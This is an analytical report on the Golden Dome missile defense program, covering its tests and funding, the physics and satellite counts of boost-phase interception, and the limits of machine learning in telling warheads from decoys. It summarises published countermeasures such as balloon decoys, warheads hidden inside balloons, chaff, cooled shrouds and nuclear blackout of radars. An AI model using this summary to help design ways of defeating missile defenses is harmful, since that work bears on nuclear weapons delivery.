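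A network of this kind has to combine reports from different radars and satellites so that commanders see each missile as a single track, a process called sensor fusion. It also has to show commanders what is happening, carry their orders to the weapons, and assign interceptors to targets so that ten aren't sent at one warhead while none are sent at another.

American forces have already networked the Navy's Aegis ships with the Army's THAAD and Patriot batteries against Iranian missile attacks, according to a 2026 statement to the House by Collins, the director of the Missile Defense Agency. Ordinary software can handle much of this work. AI could make the network faster and help it manage more sensors and weapons, but officials have not detailed which calculations they have given to machine learning or how much better it performs. Better links alone would not solve the problem of discrimination,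 because several networked sensors can track a decoy accurately and still all misidentify it as a warhead.

By August 2026, the program had held two large tests. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, says the tests were designed to check software and new connections between sensors and weapons. They also covered larger distances than earlier tests. He does not mention decoys.

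One of the tests took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Guetlein said several agencies had assembled the country's most complex integrated missile defense test in less than six months, according to Aerospace America (2026). In his view, the two tests showed that the command system, sensors and weapons would work against threats "as they are currently designed". The qualification matters because an attacker can change the design. Guetlein said White Sands was only "a fraction" of what the program had to deliver by 2028.

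Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the strongest claim about automation when he described what was apparently the same June test, which he called the program's first milestone. He said that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had worked "flawlessly and autonomously", from directing a directed-energy weapon toward its targets to destroying them. If so, the software can run a whole engagement by itself under test conditions. But White Sands is about 160 km long, far too short for a full ICBM flight, and a weapon that works there may be no use against warheads in space.

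"Autonomously" also leaves open how much a person had to approve. An operator might authorize every shot, or only watch and be ready to stop the system. Commanders could also switch it on in advance and let it choose its own targets, as SDI's managers intended to do with Brilliant Pebbles. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. This policy would be hardest to apply to interceptors in orbit, because waiting even 30 seconds for approval would use up a sixth of a three-minute boost phase. Officials have not published Golden Dome's rules for human approval.

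Outsiders have little chance to check Golden Dome's test results. In November 2026, Marcia Holmes, the program's deputy director, said the command-and-control system had passed multiple tests "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop noted that details were scarce. Hegseth sharply cut the Pentagon's independent testing office in May 2025. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said he did so partly because the office planned to oversee Golden Dome's testing. Weaker independent testing worsens the problem that Parnas saw in SDI.

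It is also easy to overstate how much industry is already building. The 12 interceptor companies have formal roles in the program, as do nine others in a consortium guiding the command network. Gibson said the program had also invited vendors with products outside the Pentagon's established programs to watch the tests. A company that attends a demonstration, or announces that it could supply part of the shield, has not necessarily sold the government anything.

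### Money and Congress

In July 2025, Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. This money has paid for most of the work so far, and the Pentagon can spend it over several years. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had committed 90 percent of the program's funding by August 2026. Holmes said in November that all of it had been committed.

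Larger totals also circulate, but they include other programs. The regular defense budget for fiscal 2026 included an estimated $36 billion for dozens of missile defense projects. Bloomberg Government's *Golden Dome Funds Hide in Fiscal 2026 Missile Defense Line Items* (2026) found that the budget documents rarely mentioned Golden Dome, which suggested that the Pentagon was applying the name to work already under way or planned. According to MeriTalk, congressional appropriators complained that they lacked the information to oversee the program and told the Pentagon to give them a spending plan and the system's design.

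For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon again requested almost all of Golden Dome's funding through reconciliation. The House bill left out that funding, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. In November, Senate appropriators released a draft that would move $9.4 billion of the request into the regular budget, according to their committee's *Defense, 2027*.

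| Golden Dome, fiscal 2027 | Regular budget | Reconciliation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request | $0.4 billion | $17.1 billion | $17.5 billion |
| House bill | $0.4 billion | none | $0.4 billion |
| Senate draft | $9.8 billion | none | $9.8 billion |

The senators said they supported Golden Dome but objected to paying for a long-term program with one-time money. Their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* points out that if Congress misses its deadline and passes a continuing resolution to extend existing funding, the extension does not cover money from reconciliation. They also want an independent cost estimate within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office has estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully carries out Trump's order.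 Guetlein says outside estimators misunderstand the Pentagon's design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it.

The reconciliation money now looks unlikely to arrive, as John Thune, the Senate majority leader, indicated in September. In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

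In late November, the government was still funded by a continuing resolution, and neither chamber's bill had become law. Holmes said she was not concerned, because the program already had its 2026 money under contract. That money can keep existing work going, but none is left for new commitments. But in August, Guetlein had warned that "There is no Golden Dome" unless Congress made funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). The program plans larger and more complex tests over the next year, but it cannot hold them without funding for 2027.

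## Physical calculations: destroying missiles during launch

Golden Dome's space-based interceptors have not flown yet, but physics limits what they could do. They are meant to hit a missile in the boost phase, while it is still accelerating and has not released its warheads or decoys, so a single hit would protect every city the missile might have been aimed at. But it is hard to get an interceptor to the missile before its engines stop.

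### About two minutes to reach the missile

Most modern solid-fuel ICBMs burn for about three minutes. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) calculates how much of that time an interceptor can use. Early-warning satellites cannot reliably detect the missile until about 30 seconds after launch, when it has climbed to 7 km, above most thick cloud. The defense then needs about 15 seconds to estimate where the missile is going. The interceptor also has to hit the missile at least 5 seconds before its engines would have stopped, because a missile that loses only its last few seconds of thrust can still reach part of the United States. That leaves the interceptor 130 seconds to reach the missile, or 100 if commanders take 30 seconds to decide whether to fire.

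An interceptor that gets close to the missile must still hit it. *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004), by three members of an American Physical Society study group, describes the last few seconds. The kill vehicle, the part of the interceptor that collides with the target, first steers toward the exhaust plume. It then has to find the much dimmer body of the missile, probably with a laser rangefinder, while closing on it at 10 km per second or more. Because the missile is accelerating and may swerve, the kill vehicle must respond within a tenth of a second.

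Even a direct hit would probably leave the warheads intact. They would fall short of their target and could explode in Canada or in a part of the United States closer to the launch site.

### The North Korean test cases

In February 2025 the American Physical Society revised its study of attacks by one North Korean ICBM or by ten fired in rapid succession. The study group modeled two real missiles. According to the society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025), the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds and the newer, solid-fuel Hwasong-18 for only 170.

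For interceptors based on Earth, the group drew on *Drone-based, Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean ICBMs* (Wells, Priedhorsky and colleagues, 2024), which simulated launches toward Boston and Los Angeles from a site about 1 km from the Chinese border, with interceptors that reached 4 or 5 km per second. To protect the whole continental United States, an interceptor had to hit the Hwasong-15 within about 260 seconds of the missile's launch and the Hwasong-18 within 145.

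Land-based interceptors would work only from China or Russia, because the missiles fly north over those countries. The fastest interceptors that fit in the Navy's launch tubes could stop a Hwasong-15 bound for the East Coast only if the ship were in a narrow strip of water and the crew fired without pausing to decide. Drones carrying 5 km per second interceptors could do the same from a similar strip, as long as North Korean air defenses reached no more than about 100 km offshore. Fighter aircraft with existing air-to-air missiles would have to fly over North Korea. None of these options could protect Boston from a Hwasong-18 launched from the same site.

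Interceptors in orbit avoid the problem of geography, but the defense needs a great many of them.

| Interceptors needed in orbit | One missile, no decision time | One missile, 30 seconds to decide | Ten missiles, no decision time | Ten missiles, 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

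The largest of these fleets would be about three times the number of active satellites reported in 2025 by Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*. Even so, the estimates favor the defense, because they assume that every interceptor works and that the attacker uses no countermeasures, and they leave Alaska and the northern edge of the country unprotected.

The Missile Defense Agency objected that the study relied on older data and left out recent upgrades. The objection is fair for the study's assessment of existing defenses, but upgrades to ground-based interceptors and radars have little effect on how many satellites pass over North Korea.

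The Society had done a similar calculation in 2003. It found that stopping a single solid-fuel missile from North Korea or Iran would take about 1,600 interceptors of 820 kg each, and that stopping a liquid-fuel missile with a 240-second burn would take about 700. By 2025 better technology had reduced the assumed weight of an interceptor to about 400 kg, but stopping one solid-fuel missile would still take 1,600 because the lighter interceptors had no more time to reach it.

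The 2025 study left out the larger and more advanced Russian and Chinese forces, so its results are a minimum for what it would take to stop a great power's second strike.

### The absentee ratio

The fleets are so large mainly because most satellites are out of range of any given launch, as SDI's planners had found. The absentee ratio is the number of interceptors that must be in orbit for each one within reach of a given launch. A rough estimate of the ratio takes three steps.

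An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the flight time available. At 5 km per second for 150 seconds, it can travel 750 km, so it can cover a circle of π × 750², or about 1.8 million square km. Satellites orbiting at 400 km are spread over a sphere with a radius of about 6,770 km and an area of 4π × 6,770², or about 576 million square km. Dividing the sphere's area by the circle's gives about 330 satellites in orbit for each one within reach. This ratio equals 4 × (orbital radius ÷ reach)².

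Because reach is squared, small changes in time or speed have large effects. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Interceptors in orbit per missile |
|---|---|
| 5 km/s for 150 seconds | 330 |
| The interceptor takes time to accelerate, at 15 times gravity | 410 |
| The circles overlap enough to leave no gaps | 390 |
| Orbits concentrate satellites near the launch latitude | as few as 160 |
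| Two interceptors in reach instead of one | 660 |
| Three-minute missile, no decision time (130 seconds) | 430 |
| Three-minute missile, 30 seconds to decide (100 seconds) | 730 |

The number of satellites needed depends on the inclination of their orbits, which is their angle to the equator. Satellites spend extra time near the highest latitude they reach. A defender that chooses an inclination slightly above the latitude where it expects to intercept missiles may need only half as many satellites, according to the American Physical Society. But missiles aimed at different cities take different paths, which makes the full reduction hard to achieve. A fleet that never went beyond 45 degrees north would also miss ICBMs launched from Russia's present bases. Polar orbits cover both Russia and China, but they concentrate satellites over the Arctic and Antarctic. At the latitude of China's main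 silo fields, using them would raise the number of satellites needed from 330 to about 390.

If we allow for both half a minute to decide and realistic acceleration, the ratio for a three-minute missile is about 1,070. *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026) reports a similar estimate from Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of any point on Earth. The Congressional Budget Office's design for stopping ten missiles uses about 7,800 interceptors.

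Much smaller estimates of how many satellites are needed are usually for a different task. For example, some articles reported that a classified 2011 study had found 24 satellites to be enough. That fleet was meant to protect aircraft carriers from missiles in midcourse, when interceptors have much more time to reach their targets.

The attacker can also raise the ratio by building missiles that burn faster. Defense Department studies cited by Wright found that designers could make long-range missiles that finish burning in less than a minute. Against a 60-second missile, an interceptor fired at 45 seconds would have 10 seconds left. Accelerating at 15 times gravity, it would cover about 7 km, which is too short a distance to get from its orbit down to the missile's altitude, however many interceptors the defender has. No country is known to have deployed an ICBM that burns this fast, but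 a rival that saw an effective boost-phase defense being built would have years to develop one.

### What AI could save

Suppose AI saved 30 seconds of detection and decision time. An interceptor traveling at 5 km per second would then have 180 seconds instead of 150, and its reach would grow from 750 to 900 km. The constellation would shrink by 1 − (750 ÷ 900)², or about 31 percent, from 330 interceptors per missile to about 230.

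Saving the same half minute helps more against a faster missile, because it is a larger share of the time available. In the American Physical Society's figures for the Hwasong-18, removing the decision time cuts the fleet by 56 percent, from 3,600 to 1,600.

Ordinary software could already launch interceptors without waiting for human approval. AI might make this less risky by recognizing a satellite launch or a false alarm that simpler software would mistake for an attack. An error would still be dangerous. A defense against North Korea would have to fire several interceptors, perhaps dozens, over Chinese territory, and those that missed could come down in China or Russia.

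Saving another 30 seconds in detection and tracking would be harder, since those steps take only about 45 seconds in total for a solid-fuel missile. Machine learning could help satellites pick out a rocket plume against bright clouds and ground, and the American Physical Society acknowledges that it might give interceptors more time to fly, though nobody has yet measured how much. But a missile climbs almost straight up early in its flight, and a better algorithm cannot detect a turn before the missile makes it.

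Experts disagree about whether to fire before that turn. Wright argues that an interceptor launched too early would need so much extra fuel to correct its course that launching early could do more harm than good. An early launch might also waste one of the few interceptors in range on a harmless rocket. In *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies* (2026), Priedhorsky and Wells, who had both worked on the Society's study, found in simulations that firing as soon as the defense identified a threat could significantly extend an interceptor's reach, if it kept receiving updates on the missile's path. Their method requires engines that can vary their thrust widely. They did not work out how to detect the launch early enough, leaving that problem to later work.

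Even if they are right, the possible gain is limited. A perfect system that fired at the instant of ignition would give its interceptors 175 seconds to reach a missile that burns for three minutes. The simple formula then gives 240 satellites per missile, compared with 730 for a system that waits for sensors and a half-minute decision. That is two-thirds fewer, but ten missiles would still require 2,400 interceptors.

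An attacker could cancel a 30-second gain for the defense by making its missiles burn out 30 seconds sooner. North Korea's move from the Hwasong-15 to the Hwasong-18 shortened burn time by about two minutes.

### Lighter and faster interceptors

AI might contribute more by helping engineers design better interceptors than through decision software. Such software cannot make a rocket burn hotter or a rival's missile burn longer, and AI cannot keep a satellite fixed over Russia.

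Weight is the main obstacle to making interceptors faster. A faster rocket must carry more fuel, plus more fuel to push that fuel, so its mass grows exponentially with the speed it must reach. Wright applied this to Brilliant Swarms, a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for 1,000 to 2,000 satellites weighing only 40 to 80 kg each. Its presenters appeared to argue that AI tracking would let the interceptors fire very early. Wright estimated that the kill vehicle alone would weigh about 95 kg, of which roughly 65 kg would be fuel and tanks for its final maneuvers.

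He then calculated how heavy each satellite would have to be for 2,000 of them, evenly spaced along polar orbits, to cover China, Russia and North Korea without gaps. With half a minute for a decision, the interceptor would need to reach 6.6 km per second and the satellite would weigh about 2,500 kg. If the interceptor fired at once, it would need to reach only 4.4 km per second and the satellite would weigh 855 kg. The time AI saved could therefore help as much by making the satellites lighter as by reducing the number needed. Over much of the area, though, this fleet would have only one interceptor in range.

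Lighter satellites would leave gaps in coverage. At a latitude of 45 degrees, 2,000 satellites weighing 240 kg each would cover less than a quarter of the sky, even if the defense spent no time deciding whether to fire. A rival could predict the satellites' orbits and launch through the gaps, so the share of missiles stopped would be smaller than the share of sky covered.

By Wright's equations, a booster with 20 percent faster exhaust would cut the weight of the 6.6 km per second interceptor from 1,775 kg to about 1,020 kg. At the original weight, the interceptor could instead reach about 580 km in 100 seconds, up from 510, which would reduce the number of satellites by around 22 percent. Halving the weight of the kill vehicle would halve the weight of the whole interceptor. AI could plausibly bring these improvements sooner, but they are much too small to offset a rival's decision to fire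 ten missiles instead of one.

### Many missiles from one place

The absentee ratio applies to each missile in a salvo launched from one area. If it takes 330 satellites to keep one interceptor in reach, a defender needs 3,300 to counter ten missiles fired together. A Russian submarine could launch sixteen missiles from nearly the same spot. Stopping them all would take about 5,300 interceptors on the simple estimate and 25,600 at the Society's rate for the Hwasong-18. For 100 ICBMs from a single Chinese silo field, the figures are 33,000 and 160,000.

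The defender needs fewer satellites when launches are spread out in distance or time. Missiles that take off thousands of kilometers apart meet different satellites, so the size of the fleet depends on the largest salvo from any one region rather than on the rival's whole arsenal. Other satellites move into place over a launch area in about 200 seconds, so a defense could treat missiles launched at longer intervals as separate attacks.

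A retaliation could be easier to stop than a first strike. After an attack, a country might have only scattered missiles and poor communications left, so its crews might fire at different times, as orders reached them. A defense that could never handle 300 missiles at once might intercept some of these. But the country could prepare by grouping its mobile launchers or setting launch times in advance, and a single surviving submarine could still fire many missiles from one place in quick succession.

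The rival could also shoot at the satellites. They have to orbit low, at about 300 to 600 km, to be close enough to a rising missile, and that puts them within range of small, fairly cheap rockets launched from the ground. The rival would need to destroy only the few satellites due overhead when its missiles took off. Jamming the satellites' communications might also work. Wright doubts that satellites could dodge, because a small homing weapon can turn more sharply than a heavy satellite.

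In peacetime, attacking the satellites would warn the United States that missiles might follow. A retaliating country would lose nothing by giving that warning, though the first strike might have destroyed some of its anti-satellite weapons.

### A more favorable reading

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, published a more hopeful assessment, *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (Williams and Dahlgren, 2022). The report argues that earlier studies relied on outdated assumptions about sensors, drones and the cost of reaching orbit. It describes drones armed with interceptors as a promising near-term defense against North Korea.

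In their simulations, an interceptor averaging 5 km per second, fired from a drone northeast of North Korea, hit a missile bound for Washington as early as 128 seconds after launch, which would be soon enough even for many solid-fuel missiles. The Society's result was bleaker partly because its interceptors took 50 seconds to reach 5 km per second, so they averaged less than 4 km per second over a 100-second flight. At an average of 4 km per second, the simulated hit came up to 158 seconds after launch, which is late for the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 but early for the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15. It is therefore reasonable to think drones could work against liquid-fuel missiles, but against solid-fuel ones they would need a faster interceptor than the Society thought likely.

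Williams and Dahlgren also counted "early intercept", a hit up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, arguing that a missile needs time to release its warheads and decoys. If they are right, those extra seconds matter far more than any time AI could save. With 250 seconds instead of 150, an interceptor's reach grows to 1,250 km and the simple ratio falls from 330 to about 120.

However, the extra time depends on how long the attacker's missile takes to release its warheads. Williams and Dahlgren cited the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, in support of the longer window, but Wright cites the board's 2011 survey of a dozen missiles as showing that they can release objects within 10 to 20 seconds. A missile with several warheads aimed at different targets has typically taken longer, sometimes minutes, but Russia's Yars-M reportedly gives each warhead its own small engine to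 speed this up. Once the main engines have stopped, the warheads are also moving fast enough to reach the United States, so hitting the missile then might only spoil their aim. With 20 extra seconds instead of 100, the ratio falls to about 250.

Williams and Dahlgren pointed out that image-recognition software had improved enormously since the studies that said a missile could not be spotted below the clouds. They still expected only small near-term improvements in timing, because defenders must wait for the missile to turn toward its target, however good their sensors are.

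Most importantly for a great power's deterrent, they also agreed with the skeptics that only interceptors in space could get close enough to Russian and Chinese ICBMs during the boost phase, and that the satellites' ability to survive an attack would be a primary concern.

### Lasers

A laser would avoid this race because its beam arrives almost instantly. It could also fire repeatedly. If it needed 10 seconds to disable each missile, it could destroy about ten in 100 seconds, so the number of weapons in orbit would no longer have to grow in step with the number of missiles launched together.

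The United States tried this with the Airborne Laser, a chemical laser built into a Boeing 747. Kleppner and colleagues estimated that if the laser met its design goal of 3 megawatts, it could disable liquid-fuel ICBMs from about 600 km away. They estimated a range of about 300 km against solid-fuel missiles, whose much tougher casings take about eight times as much energy per unit area to disable. The finished laser produced roughly 1 megawatt. In a 2010 test it destroyed short-range missiles from tens of kilometers away, and the Pentagon had abandoned the program by 2012.

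Newer lasers run on electricity and are easier to operate but weaker. The Navy's HELIOS, deployed on some destroyers, produces 60 kilowatts, one-fiftieth of the Airborne Laser's goal. In 2024 the Army sent lasers of 10 to 50 kilowatts to the Middle East to counter short-range threats, and found that they worked poorly in real conditions. The Army is seeking lasers of 100 to 300 kilowatts for possible use against rockets, drones and aircraft.

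A laser in orbit would avoid most of the dust and turbulence that weaken a beam, but the satellite would have to carry the power supply, the cooling system and a large, precisely aimed mirror. The absentee ratio would still apply, and at a range of 1,000 km the simple formula gives about 180 lasers in orbit for each one close enough to fire. The American Physical Society reported widespread agreement that no laser able to disable an ICBM in its boost phase would be feasible within 15 years, whether on an aircraft, a drone or a satellite. That forecast assumes research continues at roughly its usual pace. If AI sped it up greatly, lasers could gain more than interceptors, because lasers are limited mainly by power and beam control rather than flight time.

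## Sensor and machine-learning studies: telling warheads from decoys

If a missile survives the boost phase, the defense has far more time, but it must pick out the warheads from everything released with them. This looks like the missile defense task best suited to AI, because machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of sensor data.

### Why a balloon keeps up with a warhead

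The Earth pulls on an object of mass m with a force of GMm/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and r is the distance to the Earth's center. Dividing that force by m gives the object's acceleration, GM/r², which does not depend on m. A 1 kg balloon and a 300 kg warhead that leave a missile at the same velocity therefore follow the same path.

In the atmosphere, drag would soon separate a balloon decoy from a warhead, since a 1 kg balloon 2 m wide has almost 5,000 times as much area per kilogram as a 300 kg warhead half a meter wide. But the American Physical Society estimates that the atmosphere strips away light decoys only in about the last 10 seconds before the warhead explodes.

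### How an attacker can hide a warhead

The simplest decoy is a balloon of aluminum-coated plastic, light enough that one missile can carry many. The Society judges that it can look like a warhead to radar, infrared and visible-light sensors.

It may be easier still to make the warhead look like a decoy. In this method, known as anti-simulation, the attacker puts the warhead inside a balloon and releases it among empty ones. If the balloons all differ in shape, coating and motion, the one with the warhead doesn't stand out. A large balloon also protects the warhead, because a kill vehicle can pass through the balloon and miss the warhead inside.

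Chaff is a cloud of thin metal strips that reflect radar and hide objects among them. In a vacuum, the strips travel with the warhead instead of falling behind. An attacker can also break up the missile's last stage so that the pieces resemble warheads on radar. North Korea has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage.

An attacker could make a warhead harder for infrared sensors to detect by surrounding it with a shroud cooled by liquid nitrogen to about 77 kelvin (−196 °C). At a wavelength of 10 micrometers, a surface at room temperature glows about a million times as brightly as one that cold. Detection range varies with the square root of brightness, so a sensor able to detect the bare warhead from 1,000 km would detect the shroud's own glow from only 1 km. The shroud would also reflect some infrared light from the Earth, making it easier to detect, and it would do little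 against radar.

Special coatings can reduce an object's infrared glow without refrigeration. *Space-to-ground infrared camouflage with radiative heat dissipation* reports an outdoor test on a satellite model. To a long-wave infrared camera, the hottest part of the model appeared to be 45.5 °C, while a coated patch appeared to be 21.0 °C, almost the same as the sky behind it. This is useful against a camera on the ground, but a kill vehicle viewing a warhead against space would be much harder to fool because the background is far colder.

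A nuclear power can also interfere with the sensors. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 km wide, which would block or distort radar signals. In 1963, Pentagon researchers studied the effect of much smaller, thinner clouds on radars of the type the US now uses to track missiles. They found that these clouds shifted a target's apparent position by an average of 4 km and made its apparent radar size vary by a factor of 10,000. Higher-frequency radars might still work for part of the flight. Russia could detonate a few of its hundreds of surviving warheads this way to help the rest get through.

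Governments keep the details of their countermeasures secret, but US intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that Russia and China had been developing countermeasures for decades.

### What radar and infrared sensors can measure

A radar that uses a wide band of frequencies can sort an object's echoes by distance. Its range resolution is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, so a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz separates features 15 cm apart. The result is a range profile, a one-dimensional outline of the object. According to *Radar HRRP Sequence Target Recognition Based on a Lightweight Spatiotemporal Fusion Network*, the profile contains information about the object's shape, dimensions and most strongly reflecting parts.

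Sensors can also measure motion. Warheads usually spin to keep pointing in the right direction, and the axis of a spinning object can wobble like a top's. This wobble, called precession, changes the frequency of the echoes from different parts of the object. *Decoupling and Parameter Extraction Methods for Conical Micro-Motion Object* simulated a laser radar that estimated a cone's height, base radius, center of gravity, spin rate and wobble with an average error of less than 10 percent, as long as it viewed the cone from a suitable angle.

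These measurements still don't reveal how heavy the cone is. In free flight, an object's wobble depends on how its mass is distributed, but not on its total mass. A light shell with its mass distributed in the same proportions as a warhead's would move the same way.

Infrared sensors can detect an indirect sign of weight. A thin balloon quickly warms in sunlight and cools in the Earth's shadow, while a heavy warhead's temperature hardly changes. *An Overview of Sensors for Long Range Missile Defense* concludes that current sensors cannot tell balloons from warheads by their path or shape but may be able to do so by their infrared signature. It also notes that an attacker can alter this signature by heating or cooling the balloon. An attacker could also put the warhead inside an insulated balloon, whose surface would change temperature much as an empty balloon's does.

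| What the defense measures | What it could learn | How the attacker could prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Radar echoes | Size and shape | Put the warhead in a balloon, add chaff |
| Spin and wobble | Distribution of mass | Spin the decoys, match the warhead's proportions |
| Temperature over time | How quickly the object gains or loses heat | Heaters, coatings, insulation, cooled shrouds |
| Response to a push | Mass | Carry heavier decoys |
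| Slowing in the atmosphere | Mass relative to area | Carry heavier, streamlined decoys |

Distance limits all of these measurements. The infrared sensor on the current US kill vehicle has a 20 cm aperture, according to Wright. At a wavelength of 10 micrometers and a distance of 100 km, a sensor that size cannot separate details less than about 6 m apart, so a whole warhead appears as a point. At a closing speed of 10 km per second, the kill vehicle covers the 100 km in 10 seconds. According to the American Physical Society, it first detects the objects about a minute before impact and can make out their shapes only in the last few seconds.

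### What machine learning has achieved

Because each object appears to the sensor as only a point of light, researchers look for clues in how its brightness changes over time. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Simulation and Time-Series Classification of Ground-Based Infrared Radiant-Intensity Sequences*, trained a neural network to do this. They simulated cones, cylinders and other simple shapes, some wobbling as they spun and some tumbling, for a total of eight classes. Each of the 5,120 simulated examples recorded an object's infrared brightness over 80 seconds, as seen from a mountaintop.

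The network identified the class correctly 86 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 83 percent for the best competing method. In most of its mistakes, it confused physically similar classes, such as tumbling cones and tumbling cylinders. When the researchers added heavy noise to the test data without retraining the network, its accuracy fell to 69 percent.

This is good evidence that a single fluctuating point of light can carry a lot of information about an object. But the test was easier than a real attack, because nobody had designed the objects to resemble one another. Wang and colleagues tested the network on flight paths it had not seen in training, but the objects came from the same eight classes and had the same few spin rates and angles. They plan to use measured data in later work.

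Radar studies have similar limits. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* combined classifications from several radars, using simulated echoes from a metal cone, a metal cylinder and a combination of the two. *L1-Constrained Fractional-Order Gradient Descent for Axial Dimension Estimation of Conical Targets* also used simulated echoes to estimate the dimensions of cones. Researchers rely on simulations partly because measurements of real warheads are scarce and mostly secret. Military laboratories may have better data and results than those published.

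Recognizing objects absent from training is a separate field, called open-set recognition, and much of its radar research uses ground vehicles. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained a classifier on radar images of seven vehicles, including a tank, a truck and a bulldozer, and kept three others for testing. It found that methods better at telling the known vehicles apart were generally also better at rejecting unknown ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NHPL*, developed a method for spotting unfamiliar ground targets from their range profiles.

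That ability would be less useful in missile defense than on the battlefield, where a soldier who sees an unfamiliar vehicle can wait and look again. Labeling an object "unknown" still leaves defenders only minutes to decide whether to shoot at it, and a warhead in a new type of balloon would be as unfamiliar as a new decoy.

### Missed information and missing information

Specialists who have reviewed the existing US system consider telling warheads from decoys an unsolved problem. Lamb and Grego, who both helped lead the American Physical Society's study, say in *Golden Dome* (2025) that the Pentagon has made little progress on it. In 2012, the National Academies called it the most formidable challenge of midcourse defense.

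Whether AI could help depends on why the defense fails to recognize a warhead. Sometimes the sensors have recorded a difference between the warhead and the decoys, but the software misses it. The current kill vehicle compares its sensor data with stored information about how the warhead should look. It has little ability to receive and analyze data from other sensors, though the Pentagon's next interceptor should have a better data link. AI could plausibly recognize warheads much better by combining minutes of radar and infrared data and finding patterns that no engineer thought to look for.

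In other cases, the attacker has removed the difference before the sensors can record it, and no algorithm, however intelligent, can recover it from the same data.

How well any classifier can tell warheads from decoys is limited by the "total variation distance" between their sensor readings. This distance is 1 if warheads and decoys never produce the same readings and 0 if they produce the same readings equally often. The share of warheads a classifier catches, minus the share of decoys it wrongly flags, cannot exceed this distance. Catching 95 percent of warheads while wrongly flagging 10 percent of decoys therefore requires a distance of at least 0.85. If the distance is zero, a classifier that catches 95 percent of warheads also flags 95 percent of decoys.

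Suppose this 95 percent classifier examines 20 objects, of which one is a warhead. Before it looks, each object has a 5 percent chance of being the warhead. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged object is the warhead:

(0.95 × 0.05) ÷ (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 1/3

On average, the classifier flags 0.95 warheads and 1.9 decoys, or 2.85 objects. If the defense fires four interceptors at each, it uses 11.4 interceptors instead of the 80 it would need for all 20 objects. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting, as in the earlier examples, the defense stops the warhead with probability 0.95 × (1 − 0.45^4), or 91 percent, so 9 percent of warheads get through. Firing at all 20 objects would reduce this to 4 percent.

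If the attacker now makes the decoys identical to the warhead, a flag tells the defender nothing, and a flagged object still has only a 5 percent chance of being the warhead. To catch it 95 percent of the time, the defense must flag 19 objects and fire 76 interceptors. If it has only the original 11.4 interceptors, its best option is to spread them out, one to an object, and the warhead gets through 69 percent of the time. For an attack by 100 warheads, each accompanied by 19 decoys, the averages are:

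| Situation | Interceptors used | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 400 | 4 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 472 | 5 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 10% | 1,140 | 9 |
| Identical decoys, four shots at every object | 8,000 | 4 |
| Identical decoys, only 1,140 interceptors | 1,140 | 69 |

Better AI could help a lot as long as the decoys are imperfect. Replacing the 95 percent classifier with the 99 percent one would save more than half the interceptors and let fewer warheads through. But the attacker can add decoys. With one warhead among 100 objects, the 95 percent classifier flags about 11 objects per warhead, and the number of interceptors needed rises from 11 to about 43.

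A classifier's mistakes, like interceptor failures, may not be independent. A 10 percent error rate could mean that the classifier rejects every decoy from nine types of missile and none from the tenth. A defender might not learn which type it was facing until the attack.

### Rivals' control over the training data

Winter-Levy accepts that machine learning could help combine data from several sensors to tell warheads from decoys. But on 80,000 Hours, he argues that a classifier needs large, reliable datasets on decoys, which rivals have strong reasons to hide. Rivals could also poison the data by changing how their missiles behave in tests when they expect the United States to be watching. For example, a warhead might wobble differently in tests than it would in a war.

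An attacker can hide the data fairly easily. It might have to fly a lookalike decoy to be confident that the decoy works, but according to the American Physical Society, ground tests could be adequate for a balloon that encloses a warhead, and nobody else could observe them inside a test facility. The United States cannot get the missing data from its own tests either, since as of 2021 no flight test of its main homeland defense had included complex countermeasures.

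An attacker that falsifies the data by testing its missiles unrealistically learns less about whether they will work. The trick also relies on the defender trusting the data. A careful defender would treat a rival's tests as examples of what the rival can do, and would train its classifier on many variations.

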